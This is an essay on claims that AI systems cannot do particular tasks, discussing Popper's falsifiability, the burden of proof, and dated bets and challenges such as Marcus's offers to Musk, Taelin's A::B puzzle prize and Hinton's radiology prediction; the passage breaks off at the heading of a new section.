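# Claims that AI cannot do something: falsifiability, burden of proof and bets

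## What it means to say that an AI system cannot do something

An inability claim is a statement that an AI system, or a class of AI systems, cannot do a stated task. Such claims are about as old as the field, and Alan Turing replied to a list of them in 1950. Today most of them concern language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Some people hold that these models cannot reason, cannot plan or cannot do original mathematics. Others hold that they can, or soon will. The two sides disagree partly about the models themselves, but often they also have not agreed on what exactly the claim is, what observation would show it false, or which side has to produce the evidence. A few people have tried to resolve the dispute by writing down a test and a date and betting money on the result.

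In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) complains that people with confident opinions about AI tend to state them vaguely. They say that AIs can never reason, but avoid claims that somebody could refute, such as that an AI system will never beat a human at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo refuted that one in 2016 by beating Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Carlini says optimists are vague too, promising AIs "as smart as PhDs" without naming an exam that the AI will pass.

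### Four claims in one sentence

Take the sentence "language models cannot plan", and let planning be something plain, like working out which blocks to move, one at a time, to turn one stack into another. A person who says this could mean any of the following:

- This named model, run in this way, fails at planning problems today.
- No system of this kind can plan, however large or well trained, because of how such systems work.
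- No AI system of any kind will ever plan.
- No AI system will pass this particular planning test by the end of 2030.

Anyone with access to a model can check a claim about what it cannot do today by running the problems and counting the failures. Whether failing a planning benchmark shows that the model lacks the ability, or only that nobody elicited it, is a separate question. The result applies only to the model tested, so it stays true even if next year's model solves every problem, and it is weak evidence about what that later model can do.

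The claim about a kind of system covers models that nobody has built, so it needs a reason as well as a record of failures. For some tasks, people have offered mathematical proofs. Its scope is also the least clear. Suppose a language model writes a small search program, runs it, and reads off a correct plan. Someone can say that the search program did the planning and keep the claim that language models cannot plan. It is harder for them to keep the claim that no AI system of any kind will ever plan, because the model and its search program together are presumably an AI system.

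If no AI system will ever plan, then none will by the end of 2030 or any other date. But if none can plan by the end of 2030, one still might later. Language models might also be very bad at planning while a quite different design does it well. And even if no AI system ever plans, it could still be possible in principle, because people might simply never build one that can.

These distinctions matter in practice because people on both sides of an argument shift between the claims. A doubter tests one model, sees it fail, and concludes that no machine will ever do the task, moving from the weakest claim on the list to the strongest without new evidence. An enthusiast then shows a newer model passing and announces that the doubter was wrong. The doubter may have been wrong, but if the original claim was only about last year's model, the new result doesn't refute it.

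### Why "never" and "some day" are mirror images

The philosopher Karl Popper worked out the logic of such sentences in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), though he had physics in mind. A universal law can be restated as a "there-is-not" statement. "All ravens are black" means "there is no raven that isn't black", and Popper restated the conservation of energy as "There is no perpetual motion machine." The claim that no AI system can plan, now or at any time in the future, has the same form.

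One working perpetual motion machine would refute Popper's version of the law of conservation of energy, which is that no such machine exists. Nobody could verify it by searching, because it covers every place and time, including the future. Finding one white raven would prove the statement "there are white ravens", but failing to find one would not refute it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* makes the same point with unicorns, noting that not seeing one in a particular place doesn't show that there are none elsewhere. Popper calls both kinds of statement "unilaterally decidable", meaning that observation can settle each of them in one direction only.

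The claim "AI will never do this" can be refuted but not proved, while "AI will do this some day" can be proved but not refuted. Popper's criterion for an empirical statement is that some possible observation could refute it. The doubter's "never" meets that criterion and the enthusiast's "some day" does not, so Popper would have to class the second claim as "metaphysical", by which he didn't mean "meaningless". Carlini's example of a refutable prediction, "An AI system will be able to pass the PhD qualifying exam at Berkeley", can't be refuted as worded. The exam is a clear test, but the prediction has no date, so a believer can always answer that it hasn't happened yet.

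Popper did allow that a "there-is" statement could be useful when combined with more specific claims. Chemists looked in vain for element 72, hafnium, while they had only the statement that it existed. They found it after Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. Likewise, "some day an AI will plan" has almost no content on its own, but someone who adds which method will succeed, and what partial versions should be able to do along the way, gives others something to check.

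The other way to make such statements decidable is to put a fence around them. The website Critical Rationalism, in *Popper on Strict and Numerical Universality* (2015), contrasts two statements about thrown stones: that all of them follow parabolas, and that all the throws which people have measured so far did. Somebody could check the second by going through the records. Popper himself wrote of statements tied to a region of space and time, such as "there is no raven in the space-time region *k*". He doesn't discuss deadlines, but a deadline is just a fence in time, and the step is short:

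| Claim | If a system does the task (for dated claims, by the deadline) | If no system does (for dated claims, by the deadline) |
|---|---|---|
| AI will never do it | Refuted | Still open |
| AI will do it some day | Proved | Still open |
| AI will not do it by the end of 2030 | Refuted | Proved |
| AI will do it by the end of 2030 | Proved | Refuted |

Each claim in the top two rows has one outcome that would settle it and one that never could, and these outcomes are reversed between the two rows. Any outcome would settle the claims in the bottom two rows.

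A deadline alone is not enough to make a claim testable. Suppose the claim is that no AI system anywhere will be able to plan by 2030. Without a clear test, the two sides will reach 2031 and argue about whether what they saw was planning. Nobody can check every AI system either, since companies may have some they haven't disclosed. A workable claim is about something people can look up, such as whether anybody has publicly shown a system passing a named test by the deadline.

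### What a dated bet can show

Suppose a doubter thinks that AI will never do some task, and bets a believer that no system will do it by the end of 2030. If a system does it in 2029, the doubter loses the bet and is also proved wrong about "never". If no system has done it by the end of 2030, the doubter wins the bet but has shown only that AI has not done the task yet. The believer could still be right that AI will do it some day.

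So the stakes are unequal in a way the odds don't show. However many bets the doubter wins, they can't prove the general view that AI will never do something or refute the believer's view that it eventually will. Popper would call "never" "corroborated" after such a win, meaning only that it had survived so far and could still fail the next test.

One success refutes the claim that an AI system can never do something only if people accept that it was a success. "No conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced", Popper wrote, because a defender can always say that the experimental results are unreliable. He also thought that a few stray observations weren't enough to refute a theory, and that refutation requires an effect others can reproduce by following the instructions. If a model produces one correct plan in a thousand attempts and nobody can get it to do so again, a doubter can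 reasonably remain unconvinced. The same is true if the solution turns out to have been in the model's training data.

A doubter can also protect a claim from refutation by changing a definition. Popper mentions the view that a melting point of about 335°C is part of what the word "lead" means. On that view, a substance otherwise just like lead that melted at some other temperature wouldn't be lead, so it would refute nothing. Similarly, a doubter can say that whatever the machine did wasn't *real* planning. Popper allowed people to change definitions if they did so openly, but he treated each change as a new theory that others must test from scratch. That seems right for inability claims too. A doubter may decide after the fact that the test was a bad one, but then has to give up the old claim and write down a new one.

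Popper also accepted that every test has to stop at some plain statement that the investigators decide to accept for the time being, although logic doesn't force them to stop there. The parties to a bet make this decision in advance by agreeing on a test and a judge.

### Can anyone prove a negative?

Doubters sometimes decline to give evidence because "you can't prove a negative". The philosopher Steven Hales (2005) rejects this outright in *You Can Prove a Negative*, and the slogan is false as a general rule. It is a negative, so a proof of it would also refute it. Logicians can prove the law of non-contradiction, which is the negative claim that no statement is both true and false. Putting "it is not the case that not" in front of any claim also turns it into an equivalent negative, so anyone who can prove anything can prove a negative.

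Hales also argues that unicorns never existed, because if they had, the fossil record would contain evidence of them, and it contains none. The logic is valid. A critic can ask for proof of the premises, but that is true of any argument, and if we had to prove every premise first, we could never prove anything, positive or negative. Hales grants that searches that find nothing, like the one for Bigfoot, don't give certainty, but neither does any other reasoning from experience. People were sure that all swans were white until somebody found black ones in Australia.

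Tom Standage, an editor at *The Economist*, defends the slogan in *You can show something is definitely dangerous, but not definitely safe* (2011). He says that many people want a technology "proven to do no harm", but that this is impossible because one can look for harm in many ways, find none, and still not know that there is none.

I think both men are right, but about different kinds of negatives, a distinction that comes from Popper rather than Hales. Anyone can prove that "none of these twelve models passed this test in March" by running the test twelve times. The slogan does hold for claims that cover an unlimited number of cases, such as "no technology of this kind will ever do harm" or "no AI will ever plan". The unicorn argument works as well as it does because it concerns the past, which has left a fossil record we can examine, while no such record exists for the systems that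 people will build in 2040.

Failing to find something is usually some evidence that it isn't there, though not proof, so Standage goes too far when he adds that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the search was to find the thing. Suppose somebody thinks it 50% likely that AI will never pass a certain test, and thinks that if AI ever does pass, there is a 40% chance that it will happen by the end of 2030. That splits the possibilities into 50% never, 20% by 2030 and 30% later. If the deadline passes with no success, the 20% is ruled out, and "never" now has 50 parts out of the remaining 80, or 62.5%. If the same person had put the chance of success by 2030, given that AI ever passes, at 90% instead of 40%, "never" would have risen to about 91%. So how much a doubter's win counts as evidence depends on how strongly people expected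 the opposite.

### Who owes the proof

"The burden of proof is on you" is the other standard move, and people mean at least three things by it.

In court, the burden of proof determines who loses when neither side has proved enough. Judges need such a rule because they can't leave a case open indefinitely. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the US Supreme Court decided who carries the burden when parents challenge a school's plan for a disabled child, which the statute did not specify. The court started from the ordinary default that "plaintiffs bear the risk of failing to prove their claims", while noting that it has exceptions (quoted in JURIST, *Special education burden of proof ruling*, 2005). By six votes to two, the justices put the burden on whichever party brings the suit, parents or school (Oyez, 2005), which did not settle whether the school's plan was any good.

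In a debate, the burden of proof is the duty to give reasons for what one asserts. Bertrand Russell gave a famous illustration in *Is There a God?* (1952). He imagined claiming that a china teapot was orbiting the sun between the Earth and Mars, and that it was too small for any telescope to show. Nobody could disprove this, but Russell wrote that he would be talking nonsense if he concluded that nobody should doubt it. The person who claims the teapot exists has to give reasons to believe it.

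People usually direct Russell's teapot argument, which puts the burden of proof on whoever makes a claim, at those who say that AI will some day do something marvellous. It applies to them, since no observation can refute a claim about "some day". But the argument only justifies doubt, and "AI will never do this" goes further than doubt. Russell made this distinction himself when he declined to assert dogmatically that the universe has no purpose and said only that there was "no shred of evidence" for one. Somebody who says "I've seen no good evidence that language models can plan" is likewise expressing doubt, but somebody who says "they can't" is making a claim and must also give a reason for it.

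The third thing people mean concerns what a person should believe before hearing the arguments. Russell also used the teapot to make this point, in a letter collected in *Dear Bertrand Russell* (1969). He wrote that nobody can prove the teapot isn't there, but nobody thinks it likely enough to matter in practice. This is a judgment about probability, and it would be just as true if no one had ever claimed that the teapot existed. It rests on what everybody knows about teapots and where they are usually found. We have no comparable knowledge that makes it obvious in advance that no future machine could do a given task, or that one could.

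Aijaz and co-authors distinguish a "dialectical" burden, the duty to give supporting arguments, from an "attitudinal" one, which concerns belief. They argue that dividing the duty to argue unevenly often helps a discussion, even when the parties want only the truth. They think an uneven standard for belief makes sense only when the discussion serves some further purpose, such as deciding what to do. If they are right, "you made the claim, so you go first" is a good rule for debate, but "you haven't convinced me, so the answer is no" is a poor rule for forming beliefs about AI. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) defends applying the legal idea to ordinary disputes, against doubts from Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford. Those doubts have some force here, because a court must rule for one side, whereas two people arguing about whether an AI system can plan can both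 settle on a probability of 30%.

A bet with a deadline brings back something much like the legal burden of proof. If nobody has shown a system passing the test by the deadline, the person who bet on success pays. That person bears the risk that no evidence will appear, regardless of who started the argument, and the two parties can negotiate odds that compensate for that risk.

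## The view that whoever says "never" owes a proof or a date

On this view, anyone who says that AI will never do something, rather than just doubting that it will, must give a reason that also applies to machines nobody has built yet. If they can't, they should predict that AI won't do it before a specific date, so that the claim can be proved wrong.

### Turing on the machines people had seen

Turing (1950) collected claims of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X". The suggestions for X included telling right from wrong, learning from experience, using words properly, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing "something really new". He wrote that "no support is usually offered for these statements", and guessed that people were generalizing from the machines they had seen. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, finds them ugly, limited to one narrow job and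 useless if the job changes slightly, and concludes, mostly without noticing, that machines have to be like that.

Turing objected that these machines were a poor sample. Many of their limits came from tiny memories, and until shortly before he wrote, a machine that could store a thousand digits was very rare. A machine with so little storage can't behave in many different ways, and its monotony isn't evidence of how a machine with a million times the storage would behave. He compared the doubters to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

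Turing also had a theoretical reason to think that size might matter. In 1842 Ada Lovelace had written that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing replied that the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and the right program, it could imitate any other digital machine. If some digital machine can originate something, then a big and fast enough Analytical Engine can too. This doesn't prove that any machine can, but it means that a small universal machine may fail at a task only because it is small.

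Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's evidence gave her no reason to believe the machines of her day could think for themselves. He pointed out that this is a weaker claim than saying they couldn't.

### Why the inference fails

The common error is to conclude from the failures of current AI systems that no AI system can succeed. Generalizing from present examples works well in other fields. A chemist who has tested ten samples of pure copper can say how copper conducts electricity, because the eleventh sample will be the same material. But the makers of next year's language model will have changed its size, its training data and perhaps its training method, often to fix the failures people complained about.

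Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, discusses a popular analogy for the claim that language models will never reach some capabilities. You can get closer to the Moon by building a taller tower, and closer still in a hot-air balloon, but neither will ever get you there. Carlini used to think language models may be like the balloon. He now answers that physical laws explain why a balloon can't reach the Moon, and nobody has a law like that for language models. Doubters instead draw a line they expect models not to cross, and when a model crosses it, they draw another.

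Even a physical limit applies only to the things the physics describes. Nobody could pack a million vacuum tubes into a square inch, as he notes, but engineers then invented the transistor. Someone in the 1940s who cited that limit would have been right to say that vacuum-tube computers would never be that dense, but wrong to say the same of computers in general.

Carlini doesn't think all this settles who owes the proof. He suspects that some fundamental limit exists, but admits he has no idea what it is and no real evidence for it. Still, he wonders whether someone who expects a trend to break in the next three orders of magnitude of model growth has to explain why, when it has already held for six.

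### Wordings that can lose

Vague comparisons can be as hard to refute as Carlini's example, "AIs can never reason". In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the most intelligent AI systems "don't have as much common sense as a house cat". That may well have been true, but it is hard to think of a test that could be given to both a language model and a cat.

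Turing had already tried replacing a vague claim with one that could be refuted. The claim that a machine can never do anything really new was hard to test, because no one can be sure that their own original work didn't grow from something a teacher planted. He preferred the variant that a machine can never take us by surprise, because he could answer it directly. He said machines frequently surprised him, usually because he had done his calculations in a hurry. But he expected his critic to reply that the surprise was a creative act of Turing's own and no credit to the machine. That reply returns to a claim about consciousness, so the better wording doesn't settle the dispute.

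Carlini asks doubters to write down beforehand something specific that would make them say "I was wrong" if a model did it. He suggests looking for the *minimum* demonstration that would impress them. Settling whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science, would impress anybody, so it is too high a bar to be useful. He also offers to write a paper with any doubter who can assemble a set of problems that people find trivial and that the doubter is confident no model will solve in the near future. They would then wait a year or two. He guesses, with 70% confidence, that the models would win.

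He would have lost such a wager himself. Around 2021 he thought it obvious that training a model to predict the next word could not give "coherent responses across more than a few paragraphs". By 2025 he called his old view of language models clearly wrong. He lists other limits that people might still claim, and notes how far models have already passed them. One is that a model can never do better than the best example in its training data. Researchers had trained language models on the chess games of weak players, and the models played better than anything in those games.

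### Three claims that met a test

In January 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient, which included easy questions that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, got wrong. When asked to continue a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It continued "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole". Marcus concluded that "current systems can regurgitate knowledge" but "can't really understand" who did what to whom in a story, and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

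In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander fed nine of these prompts to a later version of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, and reported the results in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. The model now gave three as the number of trophies and Greek as the language that the person from Mykonos spoke fluently. Alexander scored it between five and seven out of nine, depending on how strictly the answers were judged. He also tried similar questions of his own, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had meanwhile published a list of failures by the original GPT-3. In one, a person drank cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and the model's continuation was that the person died. The later model scored four and a half out of six on prompts from that list, with half a point for a story in which a lawyer wore a bathing suit to court but knew that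 he would have to explain himself.

Alexander did the marking himself, so the exact scores don't mean much. Marcus's claim was about "current systems", so later results can't contradict it. But he also used the failures as evidence against the whole approach, and that argument is undercut because another model in the same line got most of the questions right two years later.

**The A::B puzzle.** In April 2024 the programmer Victor Taelin, in *A::B Prompting Challenge*, offered $10,000 to anyone who could get a language model to solve a small puzzle reliably. He had set out its rules in *GPTs dumb*. There are four tokens, `A#`, `#A`, `B#` and `#B`, and an instance is a row of them. Whenever two neighbours have their `#` signs facing each other, they react: if the letters are the same, both disappear, and if the letters differ, the two swap places. The solver goes on until no two signs face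 each other. Taelin's own example is `B# A# #B #A B#`:

1. `A#` and `#B` face each other and have different letters, so they swap. The row is now `B# #B A# #A B#`.
2. `B#` and `#B` face each other and have the same letter, so they disappear, leaving `A# #A B#`.
3. `A#` and `#A` disappear as well. The answer is `B#`.

He claimed that GPTs, by which he meant any model built on the transformer, the design behind GPT-4 and its rivals, "will never be able to perform long symbolic manipulations", however large they get. The test used random rows of 12 tokens. There are 4¹², or nearly 17 million, such rows, too many to list in a prompt. A row needs at most 6 × 6 = 36 swaps, when six tokens facing right are followed by six facing left with the other letter. Entrants could write any prompt of up to 8,000 tokens and use any public transformer model already released. The model could show its working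 but not run code, and nobody could train it on the puzzle. To win, a prompt had to get 45 of 50 instances right.

The first attempts with the best models succeeded about 10% of the time. Within 48 hours an entrant had passed 90%, according to the newsletter item *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge* (2024), and Taelin announced that somebody had beaten the challenge. So the models could already do the task when he posted it, given a good prompt.

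Taelin had hedged before the deadline, saying that he wasn't confident nobody would win and that a win at 12 tokens wouldn't show that GPTs could solve the problem in general. People had also taken a seven-token example of his as the challenge, and he had already conceded that his original statement was "absolutely wrong" and that GPTs could obviously solve those. The prize didn't refute his claim that "no GPT will ever tackle 20-token instances without using a code interpreter". That claim has no date, but it specifies a size, a kind of model and a condition, so anybody can try to refute it.

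The claim that a machine cannot do **something really new** comes from Turing's list. It has been tested, but people don't agree on the result. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. He added that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days" (quoted in Willison (2026)). The solution was new in the sense that nobody had published one before.

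But people can disagree about whether a result is "really new". When ChatGPT proved another conjecture, Scientific American judged that it had combined methods people had already tried and got slightly more out of them. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects more such cases, in which experts spend less time on a problem because it is reputed to be hard, and a model's solution shows that it was easy. Carlini had already thought that generating new knowledge might be the last barrier, but he found this very hard to state formally because most new work applies old ideas to different problems. Some proposed limits are narrower. In February 2026 the Harvard Gazette (2026) divided mathematical research into posing a good question, devising a framework for it and finding the solution, and reported that AI could not yet do the first two. That claim is about the present, but it could become a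 bounded prediction if someone specified who decides what a good question is.

### The claims that survive are easy to forget

Stories like these make doubters look foolish, partly because of which stories get told. In *AI 155 Welcome to Recursive Self Improvement* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that people say something "will never happen", it happens, and everyone shrugs. He uses letters in place of examples, so he doesn't show how often this occurs. People like to retell the claims that turned out wrong, but they rarely write posts to announce that AI still can't do something. Suppose doubters made 100 such claims and 10 turned out wrong. If people retell all 10 but only 5 of the other 90, two thirds of the claims anyone hears about will have been wrong, although the true figure is 10%.

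So we can't estimate from the anecdotes how often "never" turns out wrong, but the case against the inference doesn't need that number. Marcus's prompts and Taelin's puzzle show that a failure that looks like a limit of the whole class can disappear with the next model, or even the next prompt. Someone who sees a failure today therefore needs a further reason to think it will last.

Doubters also have a reason to want dates. "Never" can be refuted but not proved, so an undated claim can only count against a doubter's record, however good their judgement is. If a doubter said in 2020 that AI would never do some task, and AI still can't do it, they get no credit. Had they said "not before 2026", the prediction would now count as correct.

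### When "not at all" becomes "not reliably"

A doubter may reply that one success doesn't refute the claim, because the claim was about doing the task reliably. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), Marcus called it embarrassing that language models "cannot reliably solve Hanoi". The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which one moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A researcher whose experiments he was discussing told him that it hadn't helped to give the models the solution procedure, so that they only had to follow the steps.

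The claim that a model cannot do a task reliably can be true even after the model has sometimes done it. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never catches its own mistakes. It will get through 36 steps without an error about 70% of the time, and through the 100 steps of the worst 20-token A::B instance about 37% of the time. It will almost never finish the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs, which takes at least 1,023 moves. But "not reliably" is a weak basis for "never", because the same kind of system can become much more reliable just by lowering its error rate. If the model improves to 99.9% per step, it completes the 100 steps about 90% of the time and the ten discs about 36% of the time.

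"Reliably" also needs a number, because without one the claim can't be proved false. Taelin set a demanding bar of 45 correct out of 50. A prompt that works 80% of the time would clear it by luck in only about one try in twenty. He later offered a smaller prize for the cheapest solution and asked for 10 correct out of 12, which the same prompt would manage more than half the time. If a doubter says "can't" and changes it to "can't reliably" only after a success, that is a new claim, and the doubter should give it a new date.

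### When the claim is about a mechanism

Marcus answers the fixed examples differently. In a reply quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, he grants that the chance of a correct answer has gone up for any given example, but sees no reason to think that this affects the underlying problem. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, he identifies that problem as a lack of "world models", meaning internal representations of how things unfold over time. He later said in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that his main claim in 2022 was that more training data alone would not solve hallucination and reasoning. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that each new model would avoid its predecessor's blunders, and added that even if it did, this wouldn't show that it was approaching general intelligence.

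Alexander accepts the logic and says his reruns don't prove Marcus wrong. Someone could have fixed every silly mistake in ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s, and a critic could still have said correctly that it had nothing like human intelligence.

A claim about a mechanism doesn't need a deadline, any more than the conservation of energy does, but it does need a reason why systems that rely on the mechanism can't do something. LeCun has offered one, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*. He estimates that the optic nerve carries about a megabyte per second, so a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. The text that models train on would take a person 400,000 years to read, but a child takes in vastly more information by looking. He concludes that "we're never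 going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text".

Unlike most items on Turing's list, LeCun's claim comes with an argument that applies to models nobody has built. The argument has a gap, because it would also have to show that intelligence needs the extra data that children get. The claim is also limited to models trained only on text. Developers now train many models on images as well, and by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. If one of those models reached human level, that would not refute LeCun's claim.

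Marcus's version is harder to defend, because he used the failures as evidence that a mechanism was missing. If a system counts trophies correctly, either it has acquired something like a world model or counting trophies never required one. Either way, the doubter can no longer cite GPT-2's failure to count them as a sign of a lasting defect. Marcus could fairly answer that each new model has brought new failures of the same sort, and he could turn that into a prediction without knowing which questions will fail. For instance, he could predict that for every language model released before 2029, critics will find within a month twenty questions that most ten-year-olds answer correctly and the model usually gets wrong.

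## The view that whoever promises a capability must demonstrate it

No observation can refute the claim that AI will do something some day, so doubters can insist that nobody should believe in an AI capability until someone independent of its makers has demonstrated it.

### Why ask for a demonstration first

People who promise a capability often gain when others believe them. Futurism's *Smarter Than Elon* notes that billions of dollars depend on the promise of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Fortune (2024) observed that Elon Musk's forecasts are often premature, especially about products he is trying to sell. Tesla's Cybertruck, for example, came out more than two years after the date he gave. Having an interest doesn't make a forecast false, and well-known sceptics have audiences to please too. But a promise isn't evidence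 of a capability if the person would make it whether or not it was true.

Companies also choose which attempts to show. If a robot folds a shirt correctly one time in five, a company that films ten attempts has about an 89% chance of recording at least one success.

Test results can mislead even when nobody intends them to. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, the researcher Deena Mousa describes how developers training software to read medical scans leave out blurry images and cases without a clear diagnosis, so the software learns from the scans that doctors find easiest. Of the 2024 models whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from only one hospital. A tool's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals.

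Buyers and governments don't always wait for a capability to be demonstrated. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying for it in 2001, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. But when researchers looked at 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, they found that the seven clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and did not detect more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra for the software in 2018.

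That software had done well in trials, so asking only for a demonstration isn't strict enough. The trouble was partly how doctors used it. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, specialists who saw the computer's prompts caught barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without prompts caught 68%. Many of those with prompts seem to have assumed that a film was clean if the computer marked nothing on it. A doubter should ask for a demonstration in ordinary use, in which someone other than the seller chooses the cases and counts the failures. Developers who say that their model is too weak to be dangerous should provide evidence of the same quality.

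### The offers to Elon Musk

In 2022 Musk predicted that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't. Marcus had drawn up five conditions, adapting some that he and Davis had just written, and Musk would win if AI could meet at least three of them in 2029:

1. Watch a film and explain accurately who the characters are, what they want and what is happening.
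2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text.
3. Work as a competent cook in any kitchen.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert, without just gluing existing libraries together.
5. Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

In June 2024 Marcus added that one system had to meet all three. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched his stake, and other people's offers brought the total to $500,000 within days. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) wrote that people who hype AI should "stand by their claims", but Musk didn't take the bet.

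As of late 2026, there is no agreed count of the conditions AI has met. Nobody accepted the offer, so the parties never settled the ground rules or chose a judge, and every condition requires a judgment call, such as how many mistakes about a novel "reliably" allows. Even if a judge granted the first two, Musk would need a third from the same system. Cooking requires a robot, and handling "any proof" is much harder than handling many proofs. On the coding condition, Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, hadn't written any code for more than two months. But Cherny is an expert who can spot the model's mistakes, and the condition requires a long, bug-free program made for someone who can't.

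A reader commenting on Marcus's letter objected that hardly any human could meet the conditions. The objection has some merit. An AI that matched an ordinary adult at everything could follow films and novels but couldn't write the code or convert the proofs, so Musk would lose if it was also a bad cook.

Musk made a bolder forecast in March 2024, when he posted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, as FOX 35 Orlando reported. In April he gave the date as "probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025, and guessed that AI would exceed all humans combined in five years. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that the 2025 prediction was wrong, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*.

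Marcus took Musk to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do. He and Hankejh would then win by pointing to one intellectual task that the best people could do and AI couldn't, whereas in 2022 Marcus had needed AI to fail at three tasks out of five. He listed things he doubted AI would manage by the end of 2025, including writing legal briefs without inventing cases and driving reliably in an unfamiliar place, though he said it might manage a few. Commenters pointed out that the offer had no objective test.

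Musk didn't take this bet either, and his office didn't answer when the Wall Street Journal asked about it. That is only weak evidence that he didn't believe his forecast, since he had called it a guess and Marcus wrote that in Musk's place he wouldn't have taken the bet.

Gizmodo reported that Musk had moved his forecast of AGI from 2025 to 2026, and in January 2026 he was saying that it would arrive that year, according to Fortune (2026). His later forecast implies that AI able to do any human's intellectual work hadn't arrived by the end of 2025. Each forecast could be proved wrong on its date, but a forecaster who simply names a new date each time is in effect predicting only that AGI will arrive some day.

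### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would be better than these doctors at interpreting medical scans within five years, though he added that it might be ten (quoted by Data Skeptic). The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, found the argument compelling. Looking back, Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists.

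Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was bad. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, over 48% more than in 2015. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) reported in November 2026, ten years after the advice, that radiologists were still in demand. Its headline figure, a shortage of about 600 workers around San Francisco, is weak evidence about Hinton's claim because it concerns the technologists who take the images rather than the doctors who interpret them.

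The prediction is harder to score because the task in "do better than radiologists" is unspecified. One forum commenter, in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, took it to mean that by November 2026 deep learning could replace radiologists completely, apart from legal requirements. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about analysing images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He has also said he underestimated the time by about a factor of three (Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*), which would change five years to fifteen and move the date to 2031.

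If the task is spotting pneumonia on chest X-rays, Hinton was right within about a year. A 2017 model called CheXNet did this more accurately than a panel of radiologists, though again on a benchmark. Two months before his ten years were up, a team from Alibaba's DAMO Academy and several hospitals published a much broader test in *Science*. Their model, DAMO RADAR, looks for 146 conditions in 18 organs on abdominal CT scans. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, in *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), reported that the team gave scans from 300 patients to the model and to 26 radiologists. The model did better on average than 23 of them and slightly worse than the other three, who were senior radiologists.

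This is good evidence that AI can beat most radiologists at one large part of reading scans. A doubter should still want a demonstration in ordinary use, where doctors normally also consider symptoms, medical history and laboratory results. According to Qazinform's *Alibaba's AI detects cancer from CT scans*, DAMO Academy itself says the model is for research only and needs further clinical studies. Performance also varies with the kind of scan. In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, the Spanish radiologist Álvaro Palazón says AI is about as good as an ordinary radiologist on emergency X-rays of the chest, bones and joints, but worse than a specialist.

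The number of radiology jobs doesn't show whether software can read scans better than radiologists, though people often judge Hinton by it. Regulators rarely let software read scans without a doctor, and malpractice insurers are reluctant to cover it, so radiologists could keep their jobs even if the software read every scan better. Radiologists also spent only 36% of their time reading images, according to a 2012 study of three hospitals cited by Mousa. If AI did all of that reading and nothing else changed, hospitals could handle about 56% more scans with the same staff. Scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and similar growth could use up all of that extra capacity.

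### Amodei and the share of code

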